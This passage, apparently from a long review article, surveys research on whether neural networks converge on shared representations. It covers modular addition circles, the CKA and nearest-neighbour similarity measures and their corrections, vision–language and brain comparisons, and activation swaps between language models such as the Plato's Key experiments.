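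The Clock method adds the two angles. The Pizza method averages the two points and finds the answer from the line through that average and the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, and both averages lie on the same line. But 6 and 7 are close together, so their average is 97% of the way from the centre to the edge, while the average of 10 and 3 is only 26% of the way. The Pizza method therefore gives the second answer with much less confidence than the first, while the Clock method gives both with equal confidence. Networks that use the Pizza method compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

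Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform. After they isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A transformer with ordinary attention looked like a Clock. As they gradually turned attention on, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%.

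Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza methods are the same. They examined the first layer after attention, including in the models that Zhong and colleagues published, and grouped the neurons that use the same circle. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc of averages that the Pizza method predicts. A third design, which passes the two numbers on side by side without adding them, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) spread over four dimensions of the activations.

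This is good evidence that the first layers share a geometry, but the networks' outputs differed in how much they depended on the gap between the two numbers. None of these first layers is minimal. The task needs only 59 groups of inputs, one for each answer, but the disc distinguishes 1,770 unordered pairs of numbers and the torus distinguishes all 3,481 ordered pairs. In a Pizza network, some of this unneeded detail reaches the output, where confidence depends on the gap between the two numbers.

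*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks trained on modular addition are alike at a more abstract level. The networks place the numbers on several circles, each with a frequency, which is the number of steps around the circle between one number and the next. A neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer, and combining several circles leaves only one candidate. The paper reports this template in all the network designs it studied, with the number of frequencies growing roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

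Networks that follow the same template can still fail every stricter test. On a circle with frequency 1, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58. With frequency 17 they are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is one more than twice 59. Coordinates on circles with different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no linear map relates the circles of two networks that share no frequency. Both networks can still have a log loss near zero, as the permuted picture classifiers did. One-layer networks without a trainable embedding (a learned vector for each number) use all 29 possible frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

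### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other network by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

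The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical images, but their internal representations differed. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network computes one feature in several unconnected places and mixes up features that ought to be separate.

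This seems to conflict with the factoring experiments of Shai and colleagues, where gradient descent separated five hidden parts without any help, but the difference in data may explain it. The transformer was trained on a great many combinations of the five parts, and storing the parts separately helped with every combination. The picture network was trained on one skull with its mouth in one position, so its task didn't depend on whether the mouth could move independently. The theorems on optimal prediction place almost no constraint on the hidden layers of a network that has a single fixed output to match.

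### Orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples of a related task, predicting the force on a planet. If the network had organized its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics, those examples should have been enough. But its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems they sampled.

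The network may still have had the necessary information despite this result. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. A predictor that stores the shape of the ellipse and the planet's position and speed along it can forecast the path without computing a force. The force is a complicated function of these stored values, and a few examples may not be enough to learn it. The experiment therefore tests how easily a network can reuse its representation, which depends on how the information is arranged as well as what information is there.

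Vafa and colleagues also studied a network trained on the board game Othello. When they gave it new tasks, it tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. The last layer of Shai and colleagues' transformer similarly merged histories that had the same next-token forecast.

### What could select one representation?

Huh and colleagues name three pressures that might push networks towards the same representation. The first is training on more tasks, which leaves fewer representations that can support all of them. The second is capacity, because larger networks can come closer to the best solution and so are more likely to find the same one. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple solutions even when complicated ones fit equally well.

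The skull and orbit examples fit the argument about tasks, since each network had a narrow task and its representation suited little else. But a sufficient representation already contains the information needed for every task about the same outcomes, so adding such tasks doesn't rule out unnecessary detail or an awkward arrangement of that information.

More capacity helps networks converge on the same representation when they are too small to predict well. Beyond that point it can make convergence less likely, because spare dimensions leave room for information that doesn't affect the output. For example, deeper modular addition networks had perfect accuracy but were less likely to use circles. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because even the small networks could solve the task.

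Among networks that all predict optimally, only a bias toward simplicity can favor one representation over another. The noisy experiment with five parts is the most direct evidence for this bias, because the networks learned the smaller code even when it made their forecasts worse. (Researchers still dispute whether ordinary training compresses representations in general.) But what counts as simple depends on the network's design. Uniform attention makes averaging easy, while ordinary attention makes the multiplication required by the Clock method easier. Networks with different designs might therefore reach different solutions even if they share a bias toward simplicity.

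### A proof for linear networks

*Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that training selects a single representation in one restricted case, deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. Many sets of matrices have the same product and so give the same predictions, but stochastic gradient descent leads two such networks to the same representation, up to a rotation, in every pair of layers, even if the networks differ in width and depth.

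In the smallest example, which has two weights, the outcome is 6x plus random noise, and the network multiplies x by w and then by u. Any pair with uw = 6 predicts optimally, including u = 1 with w = 6, and u = 2 with w = 3. The noise leaves an error on each training example, so training keeps updating the weights even at the optimum. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so the average squared size of the updates is proportional to u² + w². That sum is 37 for the first pair, 13 for the second and 12 when both weights equal √6. The weights drift to where the updates are smallest, so the hidden value wx ends up as 2.45x or −2.45x, whatever the starting point.

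When the weights are matrices instead of single numbers, the same drift determines the hidden representation up to a rotation. This holds even if the two networks receive different data, as long as one set of inputs is an invertible linear transformation of the other. This pressure towards the same representation is separate from the three that Huh and colleagues list. It comes from the randomness of training and disappears if the training steps become infinitely small.

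The proof has demanding assumptions. Adding weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, makes the solution depend on the coordinates of the inputs, so networks with differently transformed inputs no longer match. The modular addition experiments used weight decay. More importantly, a linear network can only represent linear functions of its input, so it can't compute the log-odds from the count of heads or place numbers around a circle. The theorem explains how training could narrow the choice from any invertible linear map to a rotation, but the networks that add with different frequencies aren't linearly related.

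## How similar are the representations of large trained networks?

For the small networks in the previous section, researchers could calculate the belief states or circles that a good predictor might use, but nobody can do that for photographs or web text. Studies of large networks therefore compare the networks with one another, and their conclusions depend heavily on the similarity measure.

### Three similarity scores

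To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and record the vector each network produces for each input. If one network takes images and the other takes text, researchers use captioned photographs and treat each photograph and its caption as the same input.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's activations and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower network's activations have dimensions. The average of these correlations is the mean canonical correlation from the section on nearly optimal predictors. It stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to either network's activations.

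Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the study of neural networks, works with pairs of inputs. After subtracting each network's average vector, we make a table K of the inner products between all pairs of inputs in one network, and a table L for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² ), summed over all pairs of inputs i and j.

CKA is 1 if the tables of inner products are proportional. Rotating the vectors doesn't change their inner products, and a change of scale cancels out, so neither affects CKA. Stretching them more in some directions than in others can change it, and it depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most.

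Two of the coin predictors show how the two measures differ. Both store the first toss, but one also stores the number of heads in the last two tosses, and the other also stores the total number of heads. Over the eight possible sequences, their mean canonical correlation is 1 because a linear map relates them, but their CKA is only 0.77 because that map is not a rotation. CKA can also be high without an exact linear relation. The count of heads and the log-odds are not linearly related, but their CKA is 0.997.

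Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's k closest neighbours that two representations have in common. It ignores how far away those neighbours are and how the other items are arranged. Two networks could put animals, vehicles and food in completely different places relative to one another and still have an overlap of 1.

Kornblith and colleagues used a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA) to match up the layers of networks that started from different random weights, which earlier scores failed to do. They also found that wider networks were more alike. Networks trained on different sets of images were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

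### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks, which differed in design, training objective and data. They measured nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places and grouped the networks by how many tasks in a standard collection they could solve. Networks that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

They then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better, as measured by log loss per byte, had more neighbours in common with the vision networks, and the relation was roughly linear. The overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision network trained on images and their captions, and it fell when developers trained CLIP further to classify images.

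The highest overlap between a language model and a vision network trained without text was about 0.16. This means that an image and its caption had, on average, 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common, compared with 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference still to explain. The models also differed in size, data and design at once, so we can't tell what caused the trend.

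*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that the link between performance and similarity appeared only in nearest-neighbour overlap. A later reanalysis found that CKA also rises with model size, but much of that rise may be an artifact of how CKA is calculated.

### How unrelated networks come to look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two networks with nothing in common can have a high CKA if they are wide, meaning that they have many activations per layer.

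An equivalent formula for CKA explains why. Its numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one network and every coordinate of the other. Suppose both networks produce d random, unrelated coordinates of variance 1 for each of n inputs. In a finite sample, two unrelated coordinates still vary together slightly, and their squared covariance averages 1/(n−1). There are d² such pairs, so the numerator comes to about d²/n instead of zero. The denominator is about d + d²/n, which makes the chance score roughly

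d / (n + d).

The chance score is close to d/n when the network's width, d, is small compared with the number of inputs, n. In the networks that Gröger and colleagues tested, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. If the coordinates were independent, the chance score would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range. The activations of real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance score, but it still grows with width.

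Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n−1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of items, regardless of the networks' width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance score is 0.0098.

Depth alone can raise the similarity score between two networks. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare each layer of one network with each layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with two layers each give four comparisons, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384. The highest of many chance scores exceeds their average, and the mathematical limit on this excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the limit is 2.6 times as large for the deeper pair. The real effect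 is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but in simulations with random layers the highest CKA did rise with depth.

### What remains after the correction

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the scores and record the highest. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that the shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. A real score s then becomes

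(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.08 if the threshold is 0.35. Identical representations still score 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

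| Score | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (what remains after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence of global structure largely disappears after the correction, but that the networks do converge on which items are neighbours. They found the same pattern in networks that process video. The distances to the shared neighbours did not converge, though. When they tested local distances with a version of CKA that counts only very close items, no convergence remained after the correction.

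Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they place near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours. Their results still show a global trend, though a much weaker one, since a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero.

### Replies to the reanalysis

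In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison between nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To get a score that is global but ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two representations score well if their trees link the same pairs.

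This score also rose with model ability after the correction. You et al. then counted a shared link in full only if its length was similar in both representations, relative to their overall scale. Under their most tolerant setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91, and under a stricter one to less than 0.0001. As they tightened this requirement, the scores fell and their rise with model ability flattened, for local neighbours as well as for trees. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

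Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the minimum spanning tree is a global measure. The tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but showed no established trend with model size.

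Shi and colleagues also question the correction of CKA. The threshold comes from whichever layers score highest on shuffled data, and these need not be the layers that match best on real data. A language model with one layer of very high effective dimension can therefore get a high threshold, which lowers the corrected scores of all its layers. Within the first LLaMA family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models alone. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, corrected CKA still rose with language model size.

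The reversal in the LLaMA family is a good reason to suspect that the correction removes more than chance agreement. Shi and colleagues conclude only that the convergence of global structure remains an open question. All these analyses support a rise in shared neighbours, at least on about a thousand image–caption pairs.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In a collection of a thousand items, even nearest neighbours are far apart. If the collection contains only three cars, any network that recognizes cars will make them neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. When there are more cars, the nearest neighbour in a vision network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same make.

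Koepke and colleagues measured the overlap between nearest neighbours in a vision network and in a language model. For ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The trend with language ability also disappeared when they compared ten neighbours among a million candidates. But when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable and the trend returned. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was really agreement about broad categories.

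An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a collection grows. However, pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The change of scale therefore doesn't generally make agreement collapse, which suggests that vision and language models arrange fine detail differently.

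Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, with captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all the distances in each representation and correlated the ranks. By this measure, vision and language networks agreed only 51–58% as much as two vision networks did. By CKA, which gives most weight to the largest directions of variation, the figure was 83–92%. When they kept only the three largest directions, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the others. Networks of the same kind agree on these smaller directions, so they are not just noise.

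Longer captions helped, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing information in the captions can explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The original test also pairs each image with only one caption, though a photograph can be described in many ways. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image, or more images per caption, the overlap fell. They treat this as a flaw in the score, because an item's nearest neighbour may then be another version of the same item in one representation but not in the other.

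### Newer models and better captions

If stronger language models keep becoming more like vision networks, the models released since 2024 should extend the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the Wikipedia data. When they measured strength by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' overlap with vision networks worse than guessing their average overlap would. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to next-word prediction.

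The quality of the captions seems to explain some of this. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision network on several collections of captioned images. On short, noisy Wikipedia captions, overlap correlated only moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = 0.46). On photographs with careful human descriptions, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so clean descriptions matter even when they are short. Overlap also correlated with scores on a science test, but not significantly with scores on mathematical problems, which have less to do with what things look like.

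This supports the trend again for newer models, but not the claim about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours. In their tests on the Wikipedia data, the best overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two vision networks and about 0.5 for two language models. With better captions, the overlap between vision and language exceeded 0.3, which is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match. A newer model trained on both kinds of data scored higher still.

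Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement peaked in the later layers, but never in the last one, to which the theorem on linear identifiability applies. About 100 directions were enough to preserve the agreement, though the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. Compressing to far fewer directions destroyed it, so the three directions that dominate the overall layout of ImageNet are not enough to determine which items are neighbours.

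Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. They also report that vision-language models make fewer errors when their vision and language parts are better aligned. Besides scale, the training objective and the choice of positive pairs affect how well representations agree, as Balestriero and LeCun found.

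### What vision networks share

A single similarity score doesn't show which features two networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, separated the features that 162 vision networks share from those specific to individual networks. They took 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and computed how similarly each network represented every pair. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals and another for red things. They then matched the dimensions across networks and scored each one from 0 (found no more often than chance) to 1 (found in every network).

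The scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Two analyses of the same network matched only to about 0.84, so 0.84 is the practical maximum, and the most universal dimensions reached nearly two-thirds of it. People looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. They could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions represented kinds of object, sometimes together with a visual feature such as colour or texture.

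Mahner and colleagues found that differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with Huh and colleagues' report that better vision networks are more alike, although the two studies measured different things. The individual dimensions contributed as much to a network's similarities as the universal ones. The networks therefore share dimensions that represent object categories, but these make up only part of what each network represents.

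### Predictors of simulated worlds

Most vision networks learn to label or match images, not to predict what happens next. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to predict how a simulated scene changes after an action, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. In each system, a fixed vision network turned every frame into a list of features, and a predictor learned to forecast the features of the next frame. The systems used the same predictor design but different vision networks.

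Li and colleagues measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor that planned well. Over ten rounds of training, the overlap grew for predictors attached to several transformer vision networks but stayed low for the one attached to ResNet, an older convolutional design.

The predictors seem to have gained some of this similarity by learning to predict the same world, rather than inheriting all of it from their vision networks. After the first round, the predictors usually overlapped less with each other than the vision networks did, but their overlap then often rose again. Meanwhile, most predictors did not become more like their own vision networks.

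Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet exception to its architecture. In most of the simulated worlds, the ResNet system also planned much worse than the others, so its low overlap could just reflect poor prediction. A maze task is more informative. There, the ResNet system succeeded 76% of the time, about as often as three of the systems with larger transformer vision networks (72–74%), but its overlap with the reference was still the lowest. However, each predictor forecasts the features of its own vision network, so even perfect predictors of the same world would have different targets and would not have to agree.

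### Networks and the visual cortex

Huh and colleagues also suggested that brains might share the common representation. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) collects evidence of where brains and artificial networks differ. The networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognize objects, and Mineault reports that this figure has barely changed in ten years. Among networks that classify more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the more accurate ones tend to predict these responses less well.

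Mineault cites experiments by Muzellec and Kar in which a network's units were harder to predict from brain activity than brain activity was from the units. This suggests that networks represent features that the recorded neurons lack. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to fool them, were easier to predict from the brain. Some of the extra features may therefore be brittle, helping on one data set but of little use elsewhere.

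Other researchers have found that brains and networks share a small number of dimensions, and Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more universal dimensions better predict the same brain region in macaques. Mineault reconciles these results by noting that most similarity scores give extra weight to directions with a lot of variation. A few shared dimensions can therefore produce a high score even if each system has many smaller dimensions of its own. Vision and language models seem to differ in a similar way, since they agree most on the directions with the most variation.

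Brains of the same species agree much more closely. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) learned a separate representation for each of eight people from scans of their brains as they looked at photographs. It then found rotations that aligned these representations, without using any photographs that two people had both seen. On 515 new photographs, one person's rotated representation identified the matching photograph in another person's representation 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. But the distances between photographs correlated at only 0.63 between people, so near neighbours can match well even when the full set of distances does not.

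### Shared data or a shared world?

Networks could have similar representations because they describe the same world or because they learned from the same data. Developers train large language models on much of the same web data, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data are unattainable at this scale. It describes separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

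Comparing images with text avoids most of the direct overlap, but people still influence both. They photograph and write about many of the same things, such as dogs, cars and weddings, and divide them into the same categories. A vision network and a language model might then agree on those categories because of what interests people. Koepke and colleagues therefore expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that researchers prefer systems that behave like people and designs that suit existing hardware.

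Shared design can also make networks' representations similar before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained transformer still gives similar vectors to texts with many words in common, so two untrained transformers can place the same texts close together. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models. It matters less for vision networks, which scored close to zero before training in the study by Mahner and colleagues.

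Training on the same data doesn't guarantee that networks will form the same representations either, though it can make them more alike. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared small digit classifiers that had gone through the same stages of training in a different order. Their final accuracies were within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, but their representations still differed after 50,000 updates.

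The large studies can't separate these causes, because nobody assigned data and designs to the networks at random. The best evidence that the world itself contributes to the similarity is the agreement between vision and language networks, but that agreement is also the weakest and coarsest that researchers have measured.

### Does similar structure mean similar content?

Two networks could get a perfect similarity score and still represent different things. Suppose one predictor tracks a coin in Oxford and another tracks a coin in Seoul, and each coin has come up heads twice in three tosses. Both predictors store the same log-odds, so no one could tell from the stored numbers which coin each one tracks.

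Landau and Keren develop this objection with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state inside a system occurs whenever the system is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a horse in bad light. We would normally say that the state means "dog" and that the horse caused an error. But the state varies just as reliably with "dog, or horse in bad light", and if it means that, there was no error. Correlation alone can't settle which reading is right. Similarity scores can't either, because they compare only how states vary across inputs, and two networks might match on their mistakes as well as on their successes.

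Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the state is for. In the oldest versions of this view, functions come from evolution, so the states of artificial networks would not represent anything. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which functions can also come from learning from feedback. On that account, researchers who want to find out what a network's state represents would have to show which later parts of the network use it and how that use helps the network succeed.

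Two other critiques concern the word "Platonic". *Reality and Practice* accepts that representations converge, but points out that in Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument they converge on a statistic of the data, which is how often observations occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adds that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't literally converge on it.

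These objections don't rule out a more modest claim, that networks trained on different data come to encode similar statistical structure. Landau and Keren acknowledge this reading, which is the one the similarity scores can test. But high scores can't show that two networks use that structure for the same purpose. Researchers have to intervene in the networks to find that out.

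## Can one network use another network's representation?

Swapping activations between networks tests whether one network can use what it shares with another, which a similarity score cannot show. Researchers take an activation vector from one network (the donor), convert it with a map, and substitute it for the corresponding vector in another network (the recipient). If the recipient's later layers then produce the right output for the donor's input, they can use the donor's representation.

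However, a swap can succeed even when the representations differ. Suppose one coin predictor stores the number of heads in three tosses. Another stores the whole sequence as three digits, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and adds them up before making its forecast. A linear map that adds the digits lets the first predictor use the second one's representation. In the other direction, a linear map divides the count by three and writes the result in all three places. After one head, the sequence predictor then receives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No sequence of tosses produces that state, but its digits add up to one, so the forecast is still the correct 0.4. Both swaps give the correct forecasts, although only the second predictor stores the order of the tosses.

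### Stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the first test of this kind, model stitching, in 2015. Researchers join the front of one trained network to the back of another through a small added layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) puts the question as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" In that paper, the added layer is an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift.

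The answer depends on how researchers fit the added layer. If they train it to make the joined network's answers correct, it can produce any state that has this effect. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that such layers can perform well while producing states far from any the recipient normally has. With this training, the test can't identify which layers of the two networks correspond. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the added layer fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of the other.

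A safer method is direct matching. Researchers fit the map so that the converted vectors are close to the recipient's own vectors for the same inputs, and only then look at the output. For a linear map this is a least-squares problem, as Klabunde and colleagues note, so the result doesn't vary between training runs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds the objection that standard stitching tests only what the recipient does with a state, not which inputs would lead to it. In the coin example, the correct forecast doesn't reveal that the state (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is impossible.

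### Plato's Key

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether one language model can recall a fact from another model's hidden state, the activation vector at one token in one layer. They combined direct matching with a very restricted map.

Cheng and colleagues relied on a common account of how language models recall facts. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the early and middle layers build a state at "France" that later layers use as a key to retrieve "Paris" from the model's weights. They gave the recipient a prompt about Germany and replaced its state at "Germany" with the donor's converted state at "France". The swap succeeded if the recipient answered "Paris" instead of "Berlin".

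The conversion was

z′ = m_B + sR(z − m_A),

where z is the donor's state, and m_A and m_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient. R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and s is a single number that gives the converted states the same overall spread as the recipient's. (If the models have different numbers of coordinates, R is the nearest equivalent of a rotation.) The best R has an exact formula, which Cheng and colleagues applied to fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall.

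The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. No subject in the final test appeared in the data used to fit the map, and the layers to swap were chosen using a separate set of facts.

| State placed in the recipient | Median success | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|
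| Its own state for the new subject | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's state, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Controls, such as random rotations | – | at most 2.2% |

The first row is the fair standard of comparison, since even the recipient's own state often fails, probably because information about the original subject has already reached other parts of the network. Depending on the pair, the rotated state succeeded 60% to 93% as often as the recipient's own. Models from the same family were not consistently easier to connect. A swap from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one worked 37% of the time, while a swap from GLM-4 to Llama 3.1, which are made by different companies, worked 46% of the time, the highest rate of any pair.

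Cheng and colleagues also studied "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to recall. A rotated state from another model recovered 18% of them, while controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). This suggests that a model can fail to recall a stored fact because it forms a poor key. That conclusion depends on the donor's state being only a key. Cheng and colleagues chose the layers that gave the most successful swaps, so some donor states might already contain part of the answer.

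The experiment covered only the recall of simple facts, one hidden state at a time. It did not test whether models can exchange the states they use for reasoning or for following a long text.

### Is the relation a rotation?

Cheng and colleagues compared their map with several others, most of them more flexible.

| Alternative map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
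|---|---|---|---|
| General linear map, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| General linear map | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

If the models' keys were related only by a general linear map, a rotation should have done clearly worse than such a map, but it rarely did. The comparison somewhat favours the rotation, however, because a general linear map has about twice as many adjustable numbers, millions in models of this size, and can overfit a few thousand facts. Its fitting method also shrinks the converted states when the match is imperfect, and much of its disadvantage disappeared after rescaling. A rotation is therefore a good approximation for these keys, but the results don't establish that the relation is exactly a rotation.

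Converting a state from model A to B and then from B to C worked 99% as well, at the median, as converting it directly from A to C. We would expect this if every model held a rotated copy of one arrangement of subjects, but any exact linear maps would chain equally well. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 directions in which each model's keys varied most, the swap retained 74% of its accuracy. Each model has well over a thousand coordinates, so a small part of the space accounts for most of the swap's accuracy in recall.

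Two days after the results appeared, Trask (2026) concluded in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks are converging on "the same neurons" and that 99.99% of training extracts what developers already have. Neither claim follows from the results. A rotation turns each neuron's activation into a mixture of many others, whereas if two networks had the same neurons, reordering them would be enough to convert one network's states into the other's. And a 41% success rate on simple facts is very little evidence of what share of one network's knowledge another network has.

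### Translating text vectors without pairs

Cheng and colleagues needed pairs of states, one from each model for the same subject, to fit their rotation. Finding the map without such pairs, using only the overall shape of each model's set of vectors, is harder. It can work only if the shapes are alike and distinctive. For example, suppose two coin predictors store the log-odds of heads, one with the sign reversed. The four possible values are symmetric about zero, so the correct map and its mirror image fit equally well, and the wrong one turns an 80% chance of heads into 20%.

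Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced a method called vec2vec for text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Two sets of vectors, from different models and different texts, pass through small neural networks into a shared space and out again. Training has several aims:

- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
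- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

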